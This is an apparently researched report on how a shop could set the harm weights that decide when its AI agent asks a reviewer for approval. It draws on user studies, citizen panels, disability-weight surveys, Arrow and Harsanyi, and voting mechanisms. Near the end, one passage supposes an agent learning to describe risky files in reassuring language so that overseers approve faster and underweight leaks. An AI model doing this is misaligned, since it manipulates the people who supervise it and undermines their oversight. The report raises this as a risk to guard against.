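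A label doesn't record why a student chose it. "Ask" may mean that the harm would be large, that an error is likely, or that a review takes no time, and the scenarios don't give an error rate or a review time. When the error rate changes, the shop can keep its weights but would need new labels from the students.

Labels would be more informative if the scenarios included the error rate and the review time. Suppose a person says that the agent should ask before sending a file when 0.5% of files are misdirected and a review takes 3 minutes. The harm of a misdirected file must be above 600 reviewer-minutes. If the same person says "act" at an error rate of 0.05%, the harm must be below 6,000 reviewer-minutes. A few more questions at error rates between these two would narrow the range enough to give a usable weight.

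Some "ask" labels reflect a lack of permission rather than the size of a harm. In each of 12 pairs, the user requested the action in one case and something narrower in the other, such as a review of the calendar instead of a change to it. When the action went beyond the request, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points, while the students' share of "act" votes fell only from 81% to 53%. The shop should settle whether the agent has permission before it applies any weights.

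Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy determined the right answer, and they got 97% to 100% right. So it seems sensible for ordinary software to calculate the thresholds from the weights and give the agent an explicit rule, such as "ask before sending any file with more than 10 records".

### Which actions people want to approve

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked users directly. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), about 200 Americans imagined that they were training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant wanted to pass to a tool, they could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only. For requests about entertainment, they chose "always share" 56% of the time and "never share" 3% of the time. For requests about finance, the figures were 22% and 17%.

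People's answers were fairly consistent within each area of life, and the researchers used this to predict them. Their program combined a language model, which saw the person's earlier decisions, with the decisions of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% for people with no recorded decisions. The second number is less impressive than it looks, because 69% of the decisions were "always share" and a program that always shared would have scored 69%. (It would also have shared everything that people wanted to keep private.)

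The main limitation for approval requests is that Wu and colleagues tested the program only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, more than half of the answers were for one occasion only, meaning that the person wanted the agent to ask again, and the study can't show whether software can predict when people want this. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, emphasizes how much the answers vary between people and contexts, so one default for everyone would suit few people.

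Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied approvals action by action. In August 2026, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the person had set, and seven went beyond those tasks. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on the actions a model had flagged. A third wrote standing rules for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

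When people had to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport, which they hadn't asked it to do. Only about 35% let it buy $12 travel insurance, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions or read private messages. These four approval rates are surprisingly similar given how much the harms differ in size. People may have been judging whether they had asked for the action rather than how much damage it could do.

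The group that wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent asked, these people approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect because the rule writers saw only the actions their rules sent to them. But it shows that people who prefer to be asked don't necessarily answer carefully.

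In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action took about 8 seconds per action and blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task. If the shop's reviewer were as fast and accurate, the threshold for asking approval on a file of 50 records would fall from 0.1% to about 0.007%. A quick review that misses 40% of errors can still be worth having because it takes so little time. But the participants had no real money or data at risk, so they may have been faster and less careful than a reviewer at work.

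Other studies name considerations that a list of harms could miss. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that permission depended on the scope and risk of an action, and that they also cared whether they could undo it and work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched the agent depended partly on time and fatigue. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) interviewed blind users of agents that operate a computer, who wanted the agent to check with them before steps that were ambiguous, consequential or hard to verify. Errors that nobody notices last longer, so the shop should ask stakeholders to weight "a leak that we discover after a month" separately from "a leak that we discover at once".

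In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), asking for confirmation partway through a task also saved time compared with one check at the end. The savings were largest when the agent made a mistake early, but when the mistake came late, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. The same wrong step therefore does more harm at the start of a long task, so the shop should count the work a reviewer would have to redo as part of the harm.

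### Testing weights against later decisions

To test its weights, the shop needs reviewers to answer a second question, "Should the agent have asked you about this?", which takes one more click. An approval alone mostly shows that the reviewer thought the action was correct, not whether the agent's request was worth making. A reviewer can approve 50 refunds in a row and still be glad that the agent asked about each one.

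The records also leave out every action that the agent took without asking. If the weights are too low for some harm, the missing requests are exactly the ones that would reveal it. A test could therefore go like this:

1. Fix the weights, and calculate the expected harm of each action before anyone sees the results.
2. For a month, have the reviewer mark every request as worth asking or not, without seeing the calculated harm.
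3. Each week, show the reviewer a random sample of actions that the agent took without asking, and have them mark these in the same way.
4. For each kind of action, find the size at which the marks change from "not worth asking" to "worth asking", and compare it with the size that the weights predict.

With a 3-minute review that catches every error, the marks should change where the expected harm reaches 3 reviewer-minutes. Suppose the owner's original swing weights produce these results:

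| Action | Chance of error | Predicted change | Observed change | Weight that fits the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a customer file | 0.5% | 10 records | 10 records | 60 reviewer-minutes per record |
| Pay a refund | 2% | 167 dollars | 670 dollars | 0.22 reviewer-minutes per dollar |

The weight on records passes the test. The marks on money make more sense if the reviewer believes that only 0.5% of refunds go wrong than if the weight is four times too high. Lowering the weight to fit the marks would value an hour of review at about 270 dollars, and the reviewer earns 40. With an error rate of 0.5%, the original weight of 0.9 puts the change in the marks at 667 dollars, almost exactly where it happened. The shop should show the reviewer the error rate from the logs and repeat the test before it changes any weight.

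Weights can't be expected to predict every decision, since people's decisions don't always match their own earlier statements. In Yan's study, the outcome for an action matched the person's earlier preference in about 75% of cases, whether people were asked to approve every action or only those a model had flagged. In 56 cases, a rule writer had said "never" to an action beforehand, then chose "ask" as the rule and met the action during the day. They approved it in 24 of those cases. If the shop's weights predict 75% of the reviewer's marks, they may do about as well as the reviewer's own stated preferences would.

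The percentage means little without a comparison, so the shop should score simple alternatives on the same actions, such as always asking, weighting all harms equally, or asking about every irreversible action. It should concentrate on actions near the threshold, where different weights give different answers. It should also collect more than the 15 choices per person that Ali and colleagues used, because with 15, a single answer is the difference between 87% and 93%.

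When the weights and the reviewer disagree, either could be wrong. The 24 approvals in Yan's study might be changes of mind, since the person now knew the details, or they might have been made without checking. The shop can tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows is wrong, such as a refund to the wrong customer, with the payment disabled. If the reviewer catches nearly all of these, their marks are good evidence about the weights. If they approve half of them, the shop should discard that month's marks and use 0.5 for c in the approval rule.

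## Who should supply the weights and how to combine them

A test against the reviewer's marks can show that the weights match the reviewer's judgment, but not that this judgment should determine the weights. Approval requests take up the reviewer's time, while leaks harm customers. Suppose the shop asks customers and staff how many minutes of reviewer time preventing the leak of one record is worth, and customers settle on 240 and staff on 15. If a review takes 3 minutes and catches every error, the agent should ask before sending a 50-record file when the risk of misdirecting it is above 0.025% under the customers' weight, or above 0.4% under the staff's.

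Both groups want the agent to ask at a risk of 0.5%, and neither does at 0.01%. They disagree at 0.07%, the risk used in the rest of this section.

### The candidates

The person who answers the requests knows how disruptive an interruption is and sees each action in detail. Someone who uses an agent for their own calendar also bears most of the harm from its mistakes, so their weights should usually be used. In the shop, however, a leak harms customers, while the reviewer only loses time. In the workshop, the reviewer's initial score for review time was four times the owner's.

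The firm pays the reviewer, chose the agent and will probably face any lawsuit, so it has a good claim to weight its own losses. But harm to a customer costs the firm money only through fines, claims and lost sales. If the firm expects to lose 2 dollars per leaked record and an hour of review costs 40 dollars, preventing the leak of one record is worth 3 minutes of review to the firm, an eightieth of the weight customers gave it.

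*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) uses the term "passive stakeholders" for people who don't build or run a system but can be seriously affected by it. The shop's customers are an example. They know best what a leaked home address would mean to them, but they see no downside to extra reviews, so they can easily give a leak a very high weight. The shop could include the downside in the question by asking whether they would accept slower refunds in return for more checks.

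Security experts can estimate how often criminals use a stolen address and what this costs the victim, but they have no special knowledge of how much a customer's fear matters compared with an hour of review. Tantalaki and colleagues also warn that experts may consider too few harms and miss everyday consequences that laypeople can notice.

A regulator can protect people whom no firm would consult about harm weights, and can stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. But a regulator's single set of weights would have to fit thousands of firms, and it would be slow to change. Regulators are probably better at setting minimum protections than complete sets of weights.

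A random sample of the public can weigh both sides with no job or sale at stake. But its members need time to learn about the problem, and nobody can hold them responsible for their answer.

Finally, the AI model that runs the agent could supply the weights. It can answer immediately, even about a harm that nobody listed. But the shop would then let the agent decide how closely people supervise it.

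### Giving each group a different job

The shop doesn't need to get everything from one group. Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993), in *Public Participation in Decision Making*, describe a procedure that Peter Dienel first developed in Germany in the 1970s:

1. Interest groups name the criteria. An analyst interviews each group and merges all their concerns into one list. A group can give zero weight to a criterion it thinks irrelevant, but the criterion stays on the list.
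2. Experts estimate how each option performs on each criterion. They work in small teams, and the teams furthest from the median have to defend their estimates in front of the others.
3. Randomly chosen citizens weight the criteria after several days of lectures, hearings and field trips. They can add criteria but not remove any.

Renn and colleagues have citizens rather than interest groups set the trade-offs, because they expect "strategic game playing" in which each group picks the weights that favour the option it already wanted. The groups can still try to persuade the citizens as witnesses.

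The largest application was an energy policy study that the West German government commissioned in 1982. Thirteen interest groups named 141 criteria, about 30 experts assessed four energy scenarios, and 24 panels of about 25 citizens met for four days each. All the panels rejected the high-supply scenario and favoured conservation. Only 20% of the people invited took part, and hardly any of the participants were self-employed.

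The researchers showed participants where their weighted totals conflicted with their overall judgment, and the panels' recommendations followed the overall judgment rather than the totals. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can do the task, but weaker evidence about the quality of their weights. Its scientific advisers valued the first two steps but disagreed about whether the panels' recommendations should carry any authority on a national issue.

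A smaller trial in New Jersey went badly. In 1988 the state's environment department asked the team to let residents design the rules for spreading sewage sludge on a university's research farm. Owners of neighbouring land rejected the whole project, and the residents continued to meet without the researchers. The university then withdrew its plan. The experts had expected worries about smell, traffic and groundwater, but the residents were more concerned that people would see their farming community as a waste dump and that pollutants would stay in the soil.

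Renn and colleagues conclude that random panels are poorly suited to yes-or-no decisions and to harms that fall mainly on one group, because others can't legitimately bargain on that group's behalf. Most customers of an ordinary shop face a similar risk from a data leak, so a random panel of customers could reasonably set the weight for that harm. If the shop sold medicines, a few customers could lose much more than the rest and would need separate protection.

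Several days of meetings would cost a small shop more than the reviews would. A trade association could instead run one panel and publish the results, including the exact ranges and descriptions, for many shops to use.

### From ten professionals to 60,000 members of the public

Health researchers have weighted very different harms for decades. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the health lost to different causes worldwide, gives every condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). For the 1996 weights, ten health experts judged 483 conditions, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. After criticism of this small panel, later versions used answers from more than 60,000 members of the public.

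Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) ran the first large public survey, reported in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people answered online. Each question described two imaginary people, and respondents chose the healthier one. A statistical model turned the choices into relative weights for 220 conditions. Some online respondents also compared programmes that prevented deaths with programmes that prevented illnesses, and the researchers needed those answers to place the weights on the scale from 0 to 1.

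Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. The pooled results include each survey's own answers, which raises these figures somewhat. The pooled results had a correlation of 0.70 with the older weights, and many mild conditions received much lower weights than before. So the public and the professionals broadly agreed on which conditions were worse but often disagreed about how bad the mild ones were.

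As with the drug rankings, two sets of weights can correlate highly even when some individual weights differ greatly. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the survey with 37,318 people in Japan (*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, 2021). Their weights correlated highly with the global ones, but the weights for 55 of the 226 conditions differed by more than a factor of two.

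The comparisons with deaths worked badly in Japan. About half the respondents chose each programme, however serious the illness, so Nomura and colleagues used answers from the earlier international survey to set the scale. The shop could have the same problem, because asking how many leaked records are as bad as an hour of review is closer to these comparisons than to asking "who is healthier?". Respondents also gave inconsistent answers in 21.6% of cases when the same pair appeared twice.

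Some populations differ more. *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018* reports a rank correlation of only 0.104 between the weights of Indian communities and the global ones, but 0.82 between the two Indian states surveyed. A shop that sells in several countries shouldn't assume that customers everywhere would give the same weights.

The weights also depend on how each harm is described. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* reports that the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers rewrote its description. Nomura and colleagues mention that the new descriptions of severe hearing loss included social isolation. The shop's staff may have imagined a leaked list of email addresses while its customers imagined strangers coming to their door, so the shop should check that both groups read the same description of a leak before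 it treats 240 and 15 as a disagreement about values.

### People who know the harm and people who pay

Health economists still disagree about whether patients or the public should score quality of life. Health agencies often decide which treatments to fund using quality-adjusted life years, which multiply length of life by a score for its quality. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* reports that the British and Dutch agencies prefer scores from the public, while the Swedish agency prefers scores from patients.

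One argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for most health care. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* reports that an American expert panel made another in 1996, arguing that people who don't know which illness they will get have no reason to favour one group of patients, so their values come closer to an impartial choice.

Patients know what the illness is like. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* describes how people who only imagine a disability tend to think about the shock of acquiring it and overlook how people adapt. Adaptation can also be a reason not to use patients' values, since Salomon and colleagues note that patients who have adapted may understate how much health they have lost.

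*Whom should we ask?*, a review of this debate, separates the question of who can describe a health state most accurately from the question of who should decide how to spend public money. It calls the taxpayer argument irrelevant to the first question. The shop can use the same distinction. Customers who have been through a leak know whether it meant an evening of changing passwords or months of fraud, so the shop should ask them what happened. But they shouldn't necessarily be the only ones to decide how many hours of review are worth spending to prevent the next leak. They could testify to a random panel of customers, as interest groups do in Renn's procedure.

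The shop would also need to hear from victims who don't complain. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) bases its injury weights on the health reports of 29,770 patients in five countries. The shop could similarly follow up with everyone whose records leaked in an incident, including those who noticed no effect.

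### Averaging 240 and 15

Even after a good discussion, two groups may still hold different views. The shop then has to combine them, and at a risk of 0.07% the formula decides whether the agent asks:

| Rule | Reviewer-minutes per record | Threshold for 50 records | At a risk of 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' price | 240 | 0.025% | Ask |
| Arithmetic mean of reviewer-minutes per record | 127.5 | 0.047% | Ask |
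| Geometric mean | 60 | 0.1% | Act |
| Arithmetic mean of normalised weights | 33 | 0.18% | Act |
| Arithmetic mean of records per reviewer-minute | 28 | 0.21% | Act |
| Staff's price | 15 | 0.4% | Act |

The arithmetic mean depends on which way round the groups express their answers. Customers' 240 reviewer-minutes per leaked record and staff's 15 have a mean of 127.5. The same answers expressed as leaked records per reviewer-minute are 1/240 and 1/15. Their mean is 0.0354 records per minute, or 28 minutes per record, which raises the threshold from 0.047% to 0.21% although neither group has changed its view.

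Workshops often average sets of weights that each add up to 1, which gives yet another answer. If the shop compares only records and reviewer time, on ranges of 1,000 records and 100 hours, the customers' weights are 0.976 and 0.024, and the staff's are 0.714 and 0.286. The averages are 0.845 and 0.155, which make one record as bad as 33 minutes of reviewer time.

The geometric mean is the square root of 240 × 15, which is 60. If both prices are inverted, their geometric mean is 1/60, so the choice of unit makes no difference. This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean when the shop compares only two things.

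With three or more harms, the geometric mean has a serious flaw. Suppose customers price an hour offline at 900 reviewer-minutes and staff, who have to get up at night to restart the servers, at 14,400. The geometric mean is 3,600. The agent wants to make a server change that, if it fails, will leak 60 records and take the shop offline for an hour:

- Customers put the harm at 60 × 240 + 900 = 15,300 reviewer-minutes.
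- Staff put it at 60 × 15 + 14,400 = 15,300.
- The geometric means put it at 60 × 60 + 3,600 = 7,200.

If the change has a 0.03% chance of failing, the expected harm is 4.6 reviewer-minutes by either group's weights, so both groups want the agent to ask for a 3-minute review. With the geometric means, the expected harm is 2.2 reviewer-minutes, and the agent goes ahead without asking. Arithmetic means of the weights in reviewer-minutes put the harm of a failure at 15,300, the same as each group's own figure.

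All these calculations give the two groups equal influence, which is also a choice. If customers had three-quarters of the influence in the geometric mean, the harm weight would be 120 reviewer-minutes and the threshold 0.05%, so the agent would ask for approval before sending the file.

### What the theorems of Arrow and Harsanyi imply

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, where one person's ranking always wins, meets three conditions people might want from a voting rule. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, it must follow unanimous preferences, and its order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

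This is a real problem if the agent can ask, act or drop the task:

- The owner prefers acting to asking, and asking to dropping the task.
- A customer prefers asking to dropping the task, and dropping it to acting.
- The reviewer prefers dropping the task to acting, and acting to asking.

Two of the three stakeholders prefer acting to asking, two prefer asking to dropping the task, and two prefer dropping the task to acting, so every option loses a majority vote to another. However, if the only options are asking and acting, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply and a simple majority vote works.

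Arrow's impossibility theorem also covers only rankings, while weights measure how much worse one harm is than another. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even with this information, the impossibility remains unless the strength of one person's preference can be compared with the strength of another's.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every person and the group maximise expected utility, and the group prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem supports arithmetic averaging and rules out the geometric means in the server example. But it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets or how to put their utilities on a common scale.

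The unit determines that scale without anyone noticing. Averaging harm weights in reviewer-minutes assumes that a reviewer-minute is equally bad for a customer and a member of staff, and averaging them in records assumes the same of a leaked record. Neither assumption is very plausible, since the leaked data belongs to the customers and the staff do the reviews. Any harm weight between 15 and 240 reviewer-minutes per record is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem for some split of influence between the two groups. For example, a harm weight of 60 gives customers a fifth of the influence if the scale is reviewer-minutes, and four-fifths if it is records.

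### Medians, votes and exaggeration

People who know the formula can try to influence the result. If a customer representative who wants 240 says 24,000 instead, the arithmetic mean rises to about 12,000 reviewer-minutes and the threshold for the file falls to 0.0005%. The geometric mean rises only to 600. Staff who say 0.15 instead of 15 hardly change the arithmetic mean, but they cut the geometric mean from 60 to 6. If they say zero, the geometric mean is zero and the agent never asks for approval.

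A median limits the effect of one extreme answer. Suppose three members of staff name prices of 10, 15 and 20, and two customers name 200 and 240. The median is 20, and it stays at 20 if the second customer says 24,000. The choice of unit doesn't affect the price either. But the median depends heavily on how many seats each group has. If the shop replaces the person who said 10 with a customer who says 300, the median rises to 200 and the threshold falls from 0.3% to 0.03%.

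Taking the median of each weight separately can also override a unanimous group. If three people each give a high weight to a different harm and low weights to the other two, the median weight on every harm is low. The agent might then skip review of an action that risks all three harms, even though all three people want it reviewed.

The shop can avoid this by counting votes on actions. Software uses each person's weights to work out whether that person would want the agent to ask about the action, and the majority decides. If everyone would want the agent to ask, it asks. People gain nothing by exaggerating their weights, because a false weight can only change their vote to one they disagree with. The drawback is that a small group can be outvoted every time, even when it stands to lose a lot.

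### Minimum protections

One way to protect such a group is to have the agent ask whenever any group would want it to. In the example, the customers' threshold of 0.025% then applies to the file, and the agent asks. This rule respects unanimous views and requires no comparison between people. However, no group can prevent a request that another group wants, so adding groups can only increase the number of requests. A single group that refuses to trade privacy for anything would make the agent ask every time it handles a record, and the reviewer would soon approve requests without thinking about them.

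Alternatively, each group can set a minimum that any policy has to meet. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies a procedure in which stakeholders only say yes or no to a proposal. Its algorithms either find a proposal that everyone accepts or establish that none exists. Proposals can be random mixtures of options, and sometimes everyone accepts a mixture even though no single option is acceptable to all.

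Suppose the shop's agent sends 400 files a month, each with a 0.07% risk of being misdirected. Customers accept at most 0.1 misdirected files a month, and staff accept at most 15 hours of review. Reviewing every file takes 20 hours, which staff reject. Reviewing none leads to 0.28 misdirected files a month, which customers reject. Reviewing a random 70% takes 14 hours and leaves 0.084 misdirected files a month, which both groups accept.

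If staff accepted only 10 hours, no share of files would satisfy both staff and customers, because customers need the shop to review at least 64%. Choo and colleagues recommend changing the options in such a case. The shop could, for instance, install software that checks addresses before the agent sends anything.

The procedure assumes that people answer truthfully. A group that expects a compromise could overstate its minimum, and the algorithm would wrongly report that no solution exists. It's therefore safer for a regulator or a random panel to set the minimums for customers. A shop could combine majority votes on individual actions with one such rule, for example that the agent always asks before sending a customer file when the risk is above 0.05%.

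### Proposals for collective control of AI

Several recent papers propose giving the public or other stakeholders a say in how AI systems behave. They rarely deal with approval requests, but they raise the same question of whose weights should count.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences, to analyse decisions about AI, from whether to build a system to how it behaves in use, in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They note that different groups may deserve different influence at different stages, and argue that this influence should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers. This makes the choice of who gets how much influence visible, but someone still has to choose the council. The paper is conceptual and tests no procedure.

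In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose a severity score for AI incidents that incorporates different stakeholders' weights. They also propose giving stakeholder groups formal powers, including vetoes, for high-risk uses. They acknowledge that their way of combining weights assumes rational behaviour and may overlook strategic manipulation. This is a serious gap because a high score could shut down a competitor's system.

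The most detailed mechanism is in Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*. Stakeholders spend a special currency to support or oppose an agent that is already in use, and the agent gets computing time only if support is sufficiently ahead. For contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, the strength of each side is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

so many small contributions count for more than one large one. In their example, five supporters who give 4 each have a strength of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 has a strength of 36. The agent runs, although the opponent spent more than all the supporters together.

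The formula depends on knowing who is a separate person. If the opponent could pose as 36 people who give 1 each, the strength of the opposition would be 1,296. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. They also exclude irreversible harm, for which a fixed safety limit must take priority. A shop can't take back a leaked address, so the mechanism wouldn't cover the harm the shop's customers care about most. The mechanism may be more useful for deciding whether an agent should keep writing newsletters.

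Chandra and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem to be an agent that manipulates the people who vote on it. The shop's agent could do this without planning to deceive anyone. If reviewers answered faster when it described risky files in reassuring language, it could learn to do so, and customers and staff who read its summaries would then give leaks too little weight. People who set weights should therefore learn about incidents from the logs and from customers, not from the agent.

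### Language models as stand-ins for people

A shop that can't afford a panel might use a language model to predict how its customers would answer. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with policies against harms from AI in the media, in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. Members of the public had rated scenarios and suggested measures. The 31 measures for political manipulation alone could be combined in more than 2 billion ways, too many for people to rate. The researchers adjusted a model to match the public's ratings and used it to score the harm that remained under different combinations.

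The total score was the reduction in harm plus the public's support for the measures minus their cost, each with its own weight. When the three weights were equal, the search picked only a few popular, low-cost measures. With more weight on reducing harm, it picked many. People could use the model to explore the options, but they still had to choose between the public's wishes and the experts' cost estimates. The experts were the researchers themselves, and they agreed only moderately about the costs.

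Barnett and colleagues warn that language models reproduce averages better than the views of particular groups, especially marginalised ones. For the shop, this could mean overlooking a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner and would be harmed far more than the average customer by a leaked address. Tantalaki and colleagues combine a model's judgments with people's because a model alone can't capture what people have lived through.

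Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-offs that models make when nobody tells them whose preferences to follow. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, they gave models choices that a travel assistant might face and calculated how much the models were implicitly willing to pay for better options. The amounts were generally higher than those in studies of people, and they changed with the prompt. A shop that took its weights from such a model instead of from people could get different weights by rewording the question.

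Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Every model avoided risk, but how strongly depended on the company that made it. The models almost always rejected investments with both lower returns and higher risk, and if they preferred A to B and B to C, they almost always preferred A to C.

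The strength of their preferences was less stable. A model could value an investment differently when its place in the list changed or when a third, plainly worse investment was added. These shifts rarely reversed a clear preference, but they mattered when two options were nearly equal. At an approval threshold, acting and asking for approval are nearly equal, so the threshold depends on the model's least reliable preferences. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so the experiment doesn't show whether they would be steadier with time to reason. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano also act on very different error costs unless told otherwise, which is another reason not to rely on whichever model the shop happens to use.

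Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to follow a risk attitude they had chosen, and its choices closely matched the target. Together with the evidence that models can learn to apply a stated cost ratio, this suggests it is better to have customers and staff set the weights and the model apply them.

Before relying on a model's guess about what customers think, the shop should ask at least a few dozen real customers the same questions. It should also ask the model several times, changing the order of the options and adding an irrelevant one. If the model's weight for a record varies between 30 and 120 reviewer-minutes, the threshold for the file varies between 0.2% and 0.05%, and the model's answers can't determine whether the agent should ask for approval at a risk of 0.07%.
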